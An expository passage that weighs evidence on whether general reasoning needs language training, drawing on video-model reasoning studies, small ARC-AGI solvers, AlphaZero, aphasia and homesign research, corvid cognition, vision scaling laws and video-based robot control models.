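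The difference also affects how well these models handle long problems. A language model can write more steps for a harder problem, but a video generator normally uses the same number of denoising steps whether a maze has three turns or thirty. If it has to choose most of the route in the first few steps, it should do worst on problems that need a long series of dependent moves. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* found this pattern in Veo 3, which managed short paths with few branches but took wrong turns and did not keep to an overall plan on longer ones. Some of the weakness of video models may therefore come from how they generate video rather than from gaps in their training data.

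Researchers have started to change how models generate video. *Memento* divides a video into passes that each cover no more than one step of the problem, joined at their boundary frames. The frames then form a literal chain, because one part of the solution is finished before the next begins. In *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026), the model forms a rough plan of the video before filling in the detail. It solved 60.3% of multi-step problems, against 34.2% for a model that generated video in order without such a plan. Producing frames in order is therefore not enough by itself, and a better design can make a large difference.

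### Pictures, words and captions

Xu and colleagues also compared how much pictures and words help as intermediate steps. They used SenseNova-U1, a model that alternates between writing and drawing as it works on a puzzle. Trained on solutions with both, it scored 0.638. Replacing the written steps in the training data with meaningless text lowered the score only slightly, to 0.629, while keeping the writing and reducing each series of pictures to one lowered it to 0.527. A second model showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

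The researchers then interfered with the trained SenseNova-U1 while it was solving puzzles. Deleting its written steps lowered its score from 0.638 to 0.533, and deleting its intermediate pictures lowered it to 0.099. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of pictures relative to words, because the model continues from its last picture and has little to work from without it. The training experiment is fairer, and it suggests that written steps add almost nothing on these puzzles. But the researchers had deliberately chosen puzzles that depend on pictures, and a model that can write explanations in English has learned from text.

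In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva and colleagues (2025) compared video models and language models more directly. They added a small trainable part to a pretrained model of each type and taught both models the same tasks, including coloured-grid puzzles and route planning. The language model received each task as text, and the video model received it as images. The video model generally needed fewer examples to learn. This is good evidence that pretraining on video teaches something useful for visual puzzles that pretraining on text doesn't, or at least teaches it in a more usable form. But the tasks suited the video model better, since a path through a grid is easier to follow in a picture than in a list of symbols. We can't infer from this result which model would learn faster on a problem about contracts or prime numbers.

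It also doesn't show what a model would learn from video alone, because today's generators train on captions too, which could teach some reasoning. A caption saying that a mouse turned back because the passage was blocked, for example, shows the model which part of the scene mattered and why. The improvement from fine-tuning has the same problem, because Wan 2.2 was trained on captioned video before it was fine-tuned on VBVR puzzles.

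To find out how much video contributes, researchers would have to train two generators of the same design on the same videos, one with captions and one without. They could then teach both the same puzzles without words, perhaps by showing a few solved examples before each new one, and test them on kinds of puzzle that neither had practised. If the generator without captions did nearly as well, that would strongly support the data-gap claim, at least for visual problems. If it did much worse, captions would account for a good part of what looks like visual reasoning, although more video might still make up for the lack of them. The test would be expensive at the scale of a commercial generator, and developers have little reason to pay for it because few customers would want a video generator that can't take instructions.

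## Reasoning without language training in machines, people and animals

Some AI systems have had no language training, unlike today's video generators, which learn from captions. Programs have taught themselves board games, and small networks have learned to solve puzzles by training only on puzzles. Animals live without language, and some people have lost it or never had much of it. If any of these machines, animals or people could reason generally, and not just about one kind of problem, that would refute the claim that general reasoning requires language training.

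### Programs that teach themselves games

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). It combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores possible continuations, and at each position it follows the move with the highest score:

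score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average result the search has found after that move, and *P* is the probability the network gives that move. *N* is the number of times the search has tried any move from the position, *n* is the number of times it has tried this one, and *c* is a constant.

Suppose *N* is 100 and *c* is 1. The search has tried an obvious capture 60 times, with an average result of 0.2, and the network gave the capture a probability of 0.5. Its score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.28. A quiet move has an average result of 0.1 and a probability of 0.2, but the search has tried it only four times. Its score is 0.1 + 0.2 × 10/5 = 0.5, so the search explores the quiet move next.

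During training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these explorations before each move. After each game, training adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The search chooses better moves than the network would alone, so training on those choices improves the network, which in turn makes the search stronger. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, and it overtook the leading program, Stockfish, after about four hours.

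AlphaZero combines steps, and most positions in a long game are new to it, but they are all one kind of problem. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can only choose from a list of 4,672 chess moves, so it cannot produce a move in Go. The method also needs exact rules and a clear winner, which few problems outside games have. A successor, MuZero, learned to predict the effects of its moves without being given the rules, but it still had to learn each game separately.

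The skill can have gaps even in the game the system was trained to play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a very strong Go system that learns in much the same way. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs can beat their program. KataGo misjudged large circular groups of stones, which probably came up rarely when it played itself.

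More varied practice helps. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an agent that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning on an enormous range of computer-generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. In some tasks, the agent had to experiment to find which objects combine to make the one it needed. On tasks it had never practised, it improved over a few attempts about as fast as people did. This is much closer to general reasoning than AlphaZero is. However, every task used the same simulator and basic ingredients, so the agent had a lot of practice at that kind of problem.

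### Small networks that learn only from puzzles

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test reasoning on problems that the solver hasn't practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to reflect a shape or to let loose squares fall to the bottom. Solvers normally get two attempts, and every square has to be right. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, came out in 2025.

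Language models did badly on ARC puzzles for years, so it was a surprise when tiny networks with no language training beat some of these models. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 37.0% and 4.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its training data consisted of ARC puzzles and 160 puzzles from a similar set, with 1,000 variants of each made by swapping colours and by turning, flipping or shifting the grids.

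TRM makes up for its small size by going over the same problem many times. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, which are stored as numbers rather than words. The network updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer. It repeats this sequence three times per round for up to 16 rounds, so the two-layer network runs up to 336 times on a single grid. On very hard Sudokus, a version of TRM trained on only 1,000 examples (and shuffled copies of them) solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, while the language models in the comparison solved none.

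TRM's skill doesn't carry over from one puzzle format to another. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and the design that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes. Doubling the number of layers lowered the Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because the larger network started to memorise its small training set. Language models have improved a great deal with size, but they have had far more training data.

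### What the puzzle scores measure

TRM grew out of the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). ARC Prize, which runs the ARC competitions, analysed HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles, which is good for such a small model but lower than the 41% its developers had reported on public ones. Its brain-inspired design made little difference, since an ordinary network of the same size came within about five points. Revising the answer repeatedly mattered much more, particularly during training.

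HRM's training data included the example pairs from the puzzles it would be tested on, though not the puzzles' answers. The most important result came when ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from the training data, and the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's success therefore came from studying each test puzzle's own examples rather than from experience with other puzzles.

Training on the examples is fair, because a person also has to study them, and it shouldn't matter whether a solver learns from them by reading them or by adjusting its parameters. But people get better at puzzles with practice, and they apply what they learned elsewhere to unfamiliar ones. HRM did this only to a small extent.

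HRM also never sees the examples when it answers. It receives one grid and a label for the puzzle, and must have learned during training which rule goes with which label. TRM works the same way. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, gave a trained TRM the wrong labels, and its score fell from 40% to zero. This failure is expected, because the label is the model's only information about the rule, and a person who hadn't seen the examples would fail too. The more serious limitation is that TRM can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

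Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that much of the score came from voting. TRM answers 1,000 variants of each puzzle and submits the most common answer. With a single attempt at the original puzzle, it scored 29.25%. Repeated revision at test time raised accuracy only from 38.25% after the first step to 40.5% at the end.

In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated each grid as a picture and trained an ordinary vision network, rather than anything resembling a language model, to turn one picture into another. The network, VARC, has 18 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on about 400,000 pairs of grids, most of them extra examples of the 400 public training puzzles. For each test puzzle, they trained it further on that puzzle's examples, which took about 70 seconds. VARC scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and a combination of several such models scored 60.4%,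 about the same as the average person.

Much of this came from assumptions about vision that the researchers built in. For instance, they enlarged the grids and moved them around so that the network would learn that a pattern stays the same when its size or position changes. They also rotated the grids and swapped their colours to create more training examples. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) found that VARC remained competitive even without its earlier training on other puzzles, while TRM needed that training more. So a language-free network can learn a visual rule from a few examples, provided that its designers have told it which changes don't matter.

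CompressARC has no earlier training at all. ARC Prize (2025) describes it as a network of only 76,000 parameters that starts from random numbers on every puzzle and looks for the shortest description of the examples. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short rules using hand-written pattern detectors. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Another version rediscovered equations in physics and biology from noisy data. That is a wider range than most puzzle-solvers have, though it required designing a separate version.

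### Where the benchmark stands now

The best system in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% the year before (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The table compares this model with the earlier systems and with Frieder's entry, which runs on an open language model (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*).

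| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20 | about 4 |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| VARC | 18 million | 54.5 | – |
| AlexNot | no neural network | – | 13.3 |
| Model trained from scratch (2026) | 76 million | – | 35.7 |
| Frieder's language-model entry | 176 billion | – | 87.2 |

The last two scores come from the competition leaderboard and the rest from public puzzles, so small differences mean little. The 35.7% score is close to the 37.6% that ARC Prize reported for the best commercial language model it had verified in December 2025, so on this one benchmark, models trained from scratch are roughly a year behind. These models didn't start from a pretrained model, but a language model may have helped write their practice puzzles.

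Language models have had practice too, so comparing them with specialists doesn't simply compare systems with and without practice. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. ARC puzzles were therefore probably common in its training data.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a better test of the difference because it puts a system into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Frieder's entry reached 75.56% without training on the test games. It makes a few moves, writes down which rules it has confirmed or ruled out, and tries again. AlphaZero needed millions of games to learn chess, so this is a large advantage for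 systems with language training, and it is the kind of flexibility that general reasoning requires by definition.

None of the small networks meets that definition. They learn new rules from a few examples, which is more than their critics expected of a system without language, but every problem comes as a grid, and people chose the training variants to suit grids. Vakde, whose own small model matched TRM for less than a dollar, adds in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The results are best read as evidence that *some* of what people call reasoning doesn't depend on language. Acuaviva and colleagues' finding that a video model learned grid puzzles from fewer examples than a language model supports the same conclusion.

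### People who have lost language

Many people who can't read reason well, so reasoning doesn't require language training in the literal sense of learning to predict text. Those who think language training is necessary would reasonably count speech and sign as language training too. The remaining human test cases are people who have lost language and people who never learned much of it.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) makes the strongest case that adults can think without language, drawing partly on brain scans. Researchers first find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during ordinary sentences with activity during strings of made-up words. When the same person then does arithmetic or logic problems, those areas respond little or not at all. Difficult problems instead engage a "multiple-demand"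 system. *Commentary on "The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension"* (Caplan, 2014) describes Fedorenko's earlier evidence that this system is anatomically separate from the language areas.

Studies of people with brain damage can show that a person could do without the inactive areas, which scans can't. Rosemary Varley and colleagues, in *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), studied three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain. The men had severe trouble with grammar and couldn't use word order to tell who did what to whom. Yet they could do all the basic arithmetic operations, including subtractions where the order of the numbers matters, and calculations with brackets. Fedorenko and colleagues also cite people with severe aphasia who can reason about causes, solve logic problems and work out what someone else believes.

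Other studies of aphasia have found that reasoning suffers along with language. Baldo and colleagues, in *Is relational reasoning dependent on language?* (2010), gave a test of visual patterns to 107 people who had had strokes on the left side of the brain. Those with aphasia did especially badly on the items that required them to relate several features, even though the test used no words. But a stroke that destroys language often damages neighbouring areas too, which could explain the result. A few people who reason well with very little language are stronger evidence than a general correlation between the two losses, because they show that an adult brain can reason without language.

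People with aphasia who can still reason learned language first, so their cases don't show that reasoning can develop without it. An adult who learned to calculate with number words, for example, may no longer need the words. Lupyan et al. similarly point out that brain functions can become separate with practice. For the same reason, a language model that lost the ability to write sentences after its training wouldn't refute the claim that language training is necessary for general reasoning.

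### People who grew up with little language

Depriving a child of language as an experiment would be unethical, but some deaf children grow up without a language they can perceive because their hearing families don't sign. They usually invent gestures, called homesign, to communicate with the people around them.

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, in *Number without a language model* (2011), tested deaf adults in Nicaragua who had only homesign. These adults had jobs, earned money and lived among people who could count. When they had to hold up as many fingers as there were objects in a group, they were accurate up to three but only approximately right above that. They also had trouble matching the number of objects in one group to another when there were more than three. Unschooled hearing Nicaraguans and unschooled deaf adults who had learned a sign language as children didn't have this problem,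 so lack of schooling can't explain the homesigners' errors.

Understanding other people's beliefs seems to depend on language in a similar way. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children around 1980, the pupils developed a new sign language, and later pupils made it richer. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Pyers and Senghas gave signers a picture test that used few words. To pass, the signers had to recognise that someone would act on a belief that was no longer true. The oldest signers, who were adults but had few signs for thinking or knowing, mostly failed. Two years later they had learned more of these signs and did much better.

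These studies support a limited version of the case for language. Particular abstractions, such as exact large numbers, are very hard to acquire without words for them. The studies don't suggest that people without a full language can't reason. An adult who holds a job, handles money and deals with strangers must solve many kinds of new problems, and few machines of any sort could do as much. Homesigners may be the best counterexample, but they are an imperfect one, because homesign is itself a simple language and its users live among people whose tools and habits depend on a richer one. Some philosophers hold that thought without language is impossible, but *Language may indeed influence thought* notes that this view is much rarer among psychologists.

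### Crows and ravens

No other animal has anything like a human language, so evidence from animals avoids the problem of earlier language. *Generative Grammar* argues that people share much of their capacity for complex mental representations with other species, and experiments with birds provide some of the best evidence.

In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow drops stones into a jug to raise the water. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement by New Caledonian Crows* (2014), Jelbert and colleagues gave real crows a floating piece of food that was out of reach. The crows preferred dropping stones into a tube of water to dropping them into a tube of sand. They also chose sinking objects over floating ones, and solid objects over hollow ones. But they ignored the width of the tube, and they failed when a hidden connection meant that stones dropped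 into one tube raised the water in another.

The researchers compared this understanding with that of children aged five to seven. Ghirlanda and Lind (2017) reanalysed experiments of this type and argued instead that birds generally start close to chance and improve by trial and error as they see the food move closer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the crows failed the test with the hidden connection even though the food moved closer there too. The crows may learn by trial and error but learn faster when a connection makes sense to them.

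There is a similar dispute about planning. Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), taught ravens to open a box of food with a particular stone. They took the box away and later offered the birds the stone among several useless objects. The ravens usually took the stone and used it when the box came back, even after 17 hours. Critics replied that the ravens may simply have come to value the stone because it had led to food before. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated a simple learner of this kind and found that it behaved much as the ravens had.

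On the generous interpretation, crows and ravens show that evolution can produce some understanding of causes without language, though they solve a fairly small range of problems, mostly to do with food. If Lind is right, they are less useful as evidence about reasoning, but there is more reason to think that a machine with a crow's abilities can be built, because programmers already know how to write simple learners.

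### Whether evolution did the training

A defender of the necessity claim can accept all of this and still object that evolution shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years, and may have given them what language models get from text. In that case, the success of a crow or a homesigner is weak evidence about a network that starts from random weights.

The objection is right that animals inherit a great deal. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that a colt can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning. But he also argues that the genome is far too small to specify every connection in a large brain, so it must contain rules for wiring one instead. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can take four values, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored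 at two bytes each, takes up more than 20 times as much space.

Evolution therefore can't have given people anything like the store of facts that a language model gets from text. People must inherit something closer to a good design, with some built-in expectations and an effective way of learning. That fits Levine's view that people learn from experience by a method nobody has yet identified. A machine with such a method might not need a replacement for text.

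Finding the method could take a lot of computation. In a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all nervous systems over the course of evolution performed around 10<sup>41</sup> operations, and that one human brain performs around 10<sup>24</sup> from birth to adulthood. The second figure is less than developers now use to train a single leading language model. A language-free route could take any amount between the two, depending on how much of evolution's search researchers have to repeat. That range covers 17 powers of ten, so it is nearly useless for planning, but it shows that the disagreement is about finding the right design. Learning without language might take little computation once researchers have that design, but brute force is hopeless if they don't.

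Researchers may be able to avoid most of the search. Evolution wasn't directed at reasoning, and most of it shaped bodies, immune systems and animals that hardly think at all. It also seems to have produced flexible problem-solving more than once, since the ancestors of crows and apes separated over 300 million years ago. Researchers can study the results and build in what they learn, as Hu and colleagues did on a very small scale when they taught their network that a pattern stays the same when it is moved. Text offers an easier shortcut, however, because a model that learns from the writing of people with evolved brains gets some of the benefit of evolution without repeating it.

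The comparison with animals gives some reason to doubt that machines can learn general reasoning without language. Crows and chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as people have, but they don't do algebra. Human brains also differ from theirs in other ways, including size, so language may not fully explain the difference. But if it explains most of it, a machine could have every ability that evolution produced before language and still reason no better than a chimpanzee.

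## How much data video and robot learning need

Cotra's estimates of how much computation general reasoning without language might take span 17 powers of ten. The numbers for vision are better, because researchers have measured how much visual data a model can use as it grows. Numbers like these determine how useful the data-gap claim is to forecasters. If other data could replace text only in amounts that nobody can collect or afford to train on, the claim would be true but of little use to them.

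### How to measure a scaling law

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to divide it between a larger model and more data. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four when training corrects it, which gives the 6. With 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on about 167 billion tokens, and a model twice as large on half as many. If the model is too small, it can't learn everything the data could teach it. If it is too large, the budget runs out before it has seen enough. Researchers call the best split between size and data compute-optimal, and a scaling law says how that split changes as the budget grows.

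To find the best split, Tong and colleagues fixed a budget, trained models of several sizes until each had spent it, and plotted each model's loss against the logarithm of its size. The points form a shallow U, and the bottom of the U gives the best size for that budget. They repeated this for a series of budgets and fitted two power laws:

*N* ∝ *C*<sup>*a*</sup> and *D* ∝ *C*<sup>*b*</sup>

The exponents *a* and *b* add up to 1 because the computing budget is proportional to *N* times *D*. For language, *a* was about 0.47 and *b* about 0.53, while for vision they were 0.37 and 0.63. A developer with ten times the computing power should use about 3.4 times as much text to train a language model, but 4.3 times as much visual data to train a vision model.

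### From a small difference to a factor of 51

That modest-looking difference grows when text and vision share one model. Such a model has only one size, so the comparison depends on how much data of each kind a model of that size needs. If *N* grows as *C*<sup>*a*</sup>, then *C* grows as *N*<sup>1/*a*</sup>, and the best amount of data grows as *N*<sup>*b*/*a*</sup>. For language, *b*/*a* is 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13. For vision, it is 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70. The ratio of vision's data needs to language's therefore grows as *N*<sup>1.70 − 1.13</sup>, or *N*<sup>0.57</sup>.

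The table starts from a model with 1 billion parameters and shows how many times more data a larger one needs.

| Parameters | Growth in text needed | Growth in visual data needed | Visual growth divided by text growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 billion | 180 | 2,500 | 14 |
| 1 trillion | 2,450 | 126,000 | 51 |

The 51 in the last column would mean that a trillion-parameter model needs 51 times as much visual data as text only if the smallest model needed equal amounts of both.

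The factors of 14 and 51 are also sensitive to small changes in the exponents. If vision's data exponent were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the 14 would fall to between 5 and 6. Both factors also rely on a long extrapolation. Tong and colleagues compare their models at 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a total that a trillion-parameter model would reach after training on only 170 million tokens. Much of the growth in vision's relative need for data comes from using one model size for both kinds of data. If developers trained a separate model for each and gave both the same computing power, that need would grow only as *C*<sup>0.10</sup>, so doubling it would take a thousandfold increase in computing power.

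Mixture-of-experts models narrow the difference. They contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so a model can have many parameters without using them all on every token. With 16 times as many experts as each token used, Tong and colleagues found data exponents of 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. The same calculation as before gives a factor of about 5 at 100 billion active parameters and 10 at a trillion. The difference shrank because language needed more data. Vision's exponent rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.64, so these models make text and vision easier to combine but don't reduce the amount of data vision needs.

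### A second study found little difference

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (July 2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues measured the same kind of law and got quite different numbers. They trained mixture-of-experts models on text and on images with accompanying text. The data exponent was about 0.35 for language. For multimodal data, it rose from 0.314 with one multimodal token for every ten of text to 0.378 with three for every ten. By the same calculation, going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters would hardly change the relative need for multimodal data, multiplying it by between 0.7 and 1.4.

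Tong and colleagues scored their models on how well they removed noise from images, which rewards getting every visual detail right, while Wu and colleagues trained vision-language models, which only have to produce text. Generating images would plausibly take more data than answering questions about them. If that explains why the two studies disagree, the large factors apply to video generators but not to every system that learns from video.

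It can't explain everything, though, because the studies also report different exponents for text, 0.59 and 0.35, with the same general type of model. That gap is much larger than the one between text and vision in either study. Wu and colleagues measured loss on training data, while Tong and colleagues used data held back from training. Their models and data differed in other ways too, so forecasters shouldn't treat any of these exponents as fixed.

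A model that trains on both pictures and text has less computing power left for text, so it needs more in total to predict text as well as a text-only model. Wu and colleagues estimated that it needs 4.7% more with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9% more with three. These increases are low enough for developers to train on pictures even if the benefits are small.

Neither scaling law covers reasoning, although Wu and colleagues tested their models on it separately. A scaling law for drawing describes how much data a model needs to draw better, but a model could follow that law perfectly without learning to plan a journey. The laws don't show how fast scores on unfamiliar problems rise with the amount of uncaptioned video, which is the number that would help most in evaluating the data-gap claim.

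### How much text and video there is

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that people have published roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable text, though this could be off by about a factor of three in either direction. By LeCun's figures, a typical language model already trains on about a tenth of that. Tong and colleagues say high-quality text is nearly exhausted, and they give this as a practical reason to turn to video.

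Video is plentiful. YouTube has reported that users upload more than 500 hours of it a minute, or about 260 million hours a year. Tong and colleagues used one frame per second, at a size that divides into 256 patches. Counting each patch as a token, an hour of video is about 920,000 tokens, and a year of YouTube uploads is about 240 trillion, nearly as many as in all the usable text.

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters did best with 20 billion tokens each of text and visual data. By the growth rates in the table, a 100-billion-parameter model would need 50 trillion visual tokens. That is about 55 million hours of video, or eleven weeks of YouTube uploads, and training on it would take about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which a large developer could afford. A trillion-parameter model would need 2,500 trillion visual tokens. That equals about ten years of uploads, so there might just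 be enough video. But the training would take 1.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, so computing power would probably run out first. Tong and colleagues also say that vision's needs at this size would exceed the data and computing power now used to train language models.

However, much of that video would add very little. In *V-JEPA 2*, increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos and images raised a model's average score for recognising actions and objects by only about one point. Carefully selecting clips from a large collection of YouTube videos, instead of using the collection unfiltered, raised the average by 1.4 points. For this small model, with about 300 million parameters, choosing better video helped at least as much as adding ten times more of it. Larger models benefited more from the full collection.

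### What video leaves out

A video of someone tightening a screw shows the screwdriver turning, but not how hard the person is pushing or that they felt the thread catch. Unless the person mentions it, viewers also can't tell that they are mending a chair for a guest. A robot needs at least some of this information, and it has to send commands to its motors, which ordinary video doesn't include.

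Recordings from real robots are scarce. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists three public collections that together hold about 4,500 hours before cleaning. NVIDIA trained its video model Cosmos on 20 million hours of video, over 4,000 times as much. Companies also have private recordings, but people have to operate the robots to make most of them, so the supply grows slowly.

Developers can partly avoid the shortage by dividing the problem in two. A model can learn from ordinary video what should happen next, and then learn from a small number of robot recordings which movements make it happen. The second part, which researchers call inverse dynamics, is much easier to learn. For example, if the predicted video shows the gripper five centimetres further left one second later, working out the movement requires little knowledge of kitchens.

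*VLA-JEPA* (2026) gives an example of what human video can add. After a failed grasp, two models from Physical Intelligence didn't open the gripper and try again, because their training recordings for the task contained no second attempts. VLA-JEPA did try again. It had also trained on videos of people, who often fumble and retry. The paper argues that the model could already grasp and only had to learn when to repeat the action. The result is small, but videos of people contain many retries, which robot recordings often lack because the people who make them usually leave out the failures.

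### A robot that learned without language

V-JEPA 2 is a good test of this approach because its controller uses no text. The model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then froze it and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of robot arm video and the arm's recorded positions. The robot data didn't include labels for which task the arm was doing or whether it had succeeded.

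In tests, the model controlled robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, an earlier robot model trained on over a million recordings, managed 15% and 10%. In a separate test of grasping, the newer model succeeded with the cup in 65% of attempts and with the box in 25%.

The researchers also adapted Cosmos to control the arm. It never completed the pick-and-place task, although it had been trained on far more video than V-JEPA 2. This somewhat supports LeCun's view that predicting pixels is the wrong problem. But Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it evaluated only a tenth as many options. It might have done better with more computing power. The researchers also knew of no earlier attempt to control a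 robot with it.

The researchers also helped the arm a lot. For each pick-and-place task, they gave it three pictures to aim for in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. Without the intermediate pictures, the system would have had to plan further ahead, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. The experiment shows that a robot can learn simple handling from video and very little robot data, but the people who chose the pictures did most of the reasoning about what to do.

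### Swapping the core of a robot model

Many newer robot models start from a video generator instead of a vision-language model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes these world-action models, which learn to predict both what the robot's cameras will see and how the robot should move. A standard vision-language-action model, by contrast, learns physics only from robot recordings.

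Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this difference at NVIDIA in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. They built their model, DreamZero, on a 14-billion-parameter video generator from the Wan family. DreamZero predicts a short video along with the movements that would produce it. The robot carries out the movements, and the system replaces the predicted frames with real camera frames before it predicts again, so errors don't accumulate.

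NVIDIA researchers trained DreamZero and two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, on the same 500 or so hours of recordings from a two-armed robot. They then tested all three on ten tasks absent from those recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects. DreamZero completed 39.5% of the steps on average. The best result from the other two models was 16.3%, from a version that had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. Without that earlier training, both models scored below 1%.

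Ye and colleagues also swapped the core while keeping the total size about the same. On easy pick-and-place tasks, the video-based model scored 50% at 14 billion parameters and 21% at 5 billion, while the versions with a vision-language core scored zero at both sizes. This comparison put the vision-language cores at a disadvantage, because the researchers removed half of their layers to match the sizes, and all the models processed only an eighth as many training examples as in the main experiment. But the competing models without earlier robot training also did very badly in the main experiment, so the short training can't be the whole explanation.

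Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the video it predicted, which the robot then carried out. That is encouraging for the data-gap claim, because better video models should then lead directly to better robots. Ye and colleagues also showed the model videos of nine of the unfamiliar tasks, without any record of the movements. Twelve minutes of people doing the tasks raised its average progress from 38.3% to 54.3%, and 20 minutes of a different robot doing them raised it to 55.4%. The margins of error are wide, and because the videos showed the same tasks as the test, this is closer to learning by demonstration than to general skill.

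Wang and colleagues found that neither video-based nor language-based models were better overall. They trained their own video-based model, OpenWAM-α, on about 6,400 hours of human, robot and simulated recordings, and compared it with published results for both types. The video-based models did better than the language-based ones in conditions like those they had trained on, but worse in unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues think small errors build up when a model predicts many frames ahead, and build up faster in unfamiliar scenes.

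This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, but the tests involved different kinds of novelty. DreamZero faced tasks that required new movements. OpenWAM-α had its largest losses on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that keeps the tasks the same but moves the camera, changes the lighting, adds visual noise or rewords the instructions. A video generator may well be better at predicting unfamiliar movements but more affected by a change in camera angle. On a real single-armed robot, though, OpenWAM-α succeeded in 82.5% of attempts, compared with 55% for π0.5.

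### Removing the language model and the video generator

In *V-JEPA Policy*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further and used neither a vision-language model nor a video generator. They kept a frozen encoder from V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2, and trained everything that predicts or acts from scratch. The only part with language training is T5, a frozen text model that converts the instruction into numbers. The policy has 0.9 billion parameters, excluding T5.

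On LIBERO-Plus, it succeeded 79.3% of the time after learning only from the demonstrations for the test. When Zhang and colleagues first trained the predictor on robot videos with written instructions but no record of the movements, the success rate rose to 91.5%. Training for much longer on the original demonstrations instead raised it only to 81.6%. The table compares these results with those of other models, using figures from Zhang and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues.

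| Robot model | Core | Earlier training on robot movements | LIBERO-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA Policy, with extra video | V-JEPA encoder | No | 91.5 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | Vision-language model | Yes | 89.0 |
| ABot-M0.5 | Video model | Yes | 83.4 |
| ImageWAM | Image-editing model | No | 83.1 |
| π0.5 | Vision-language model | Yes | 80.7 or 84.4 |
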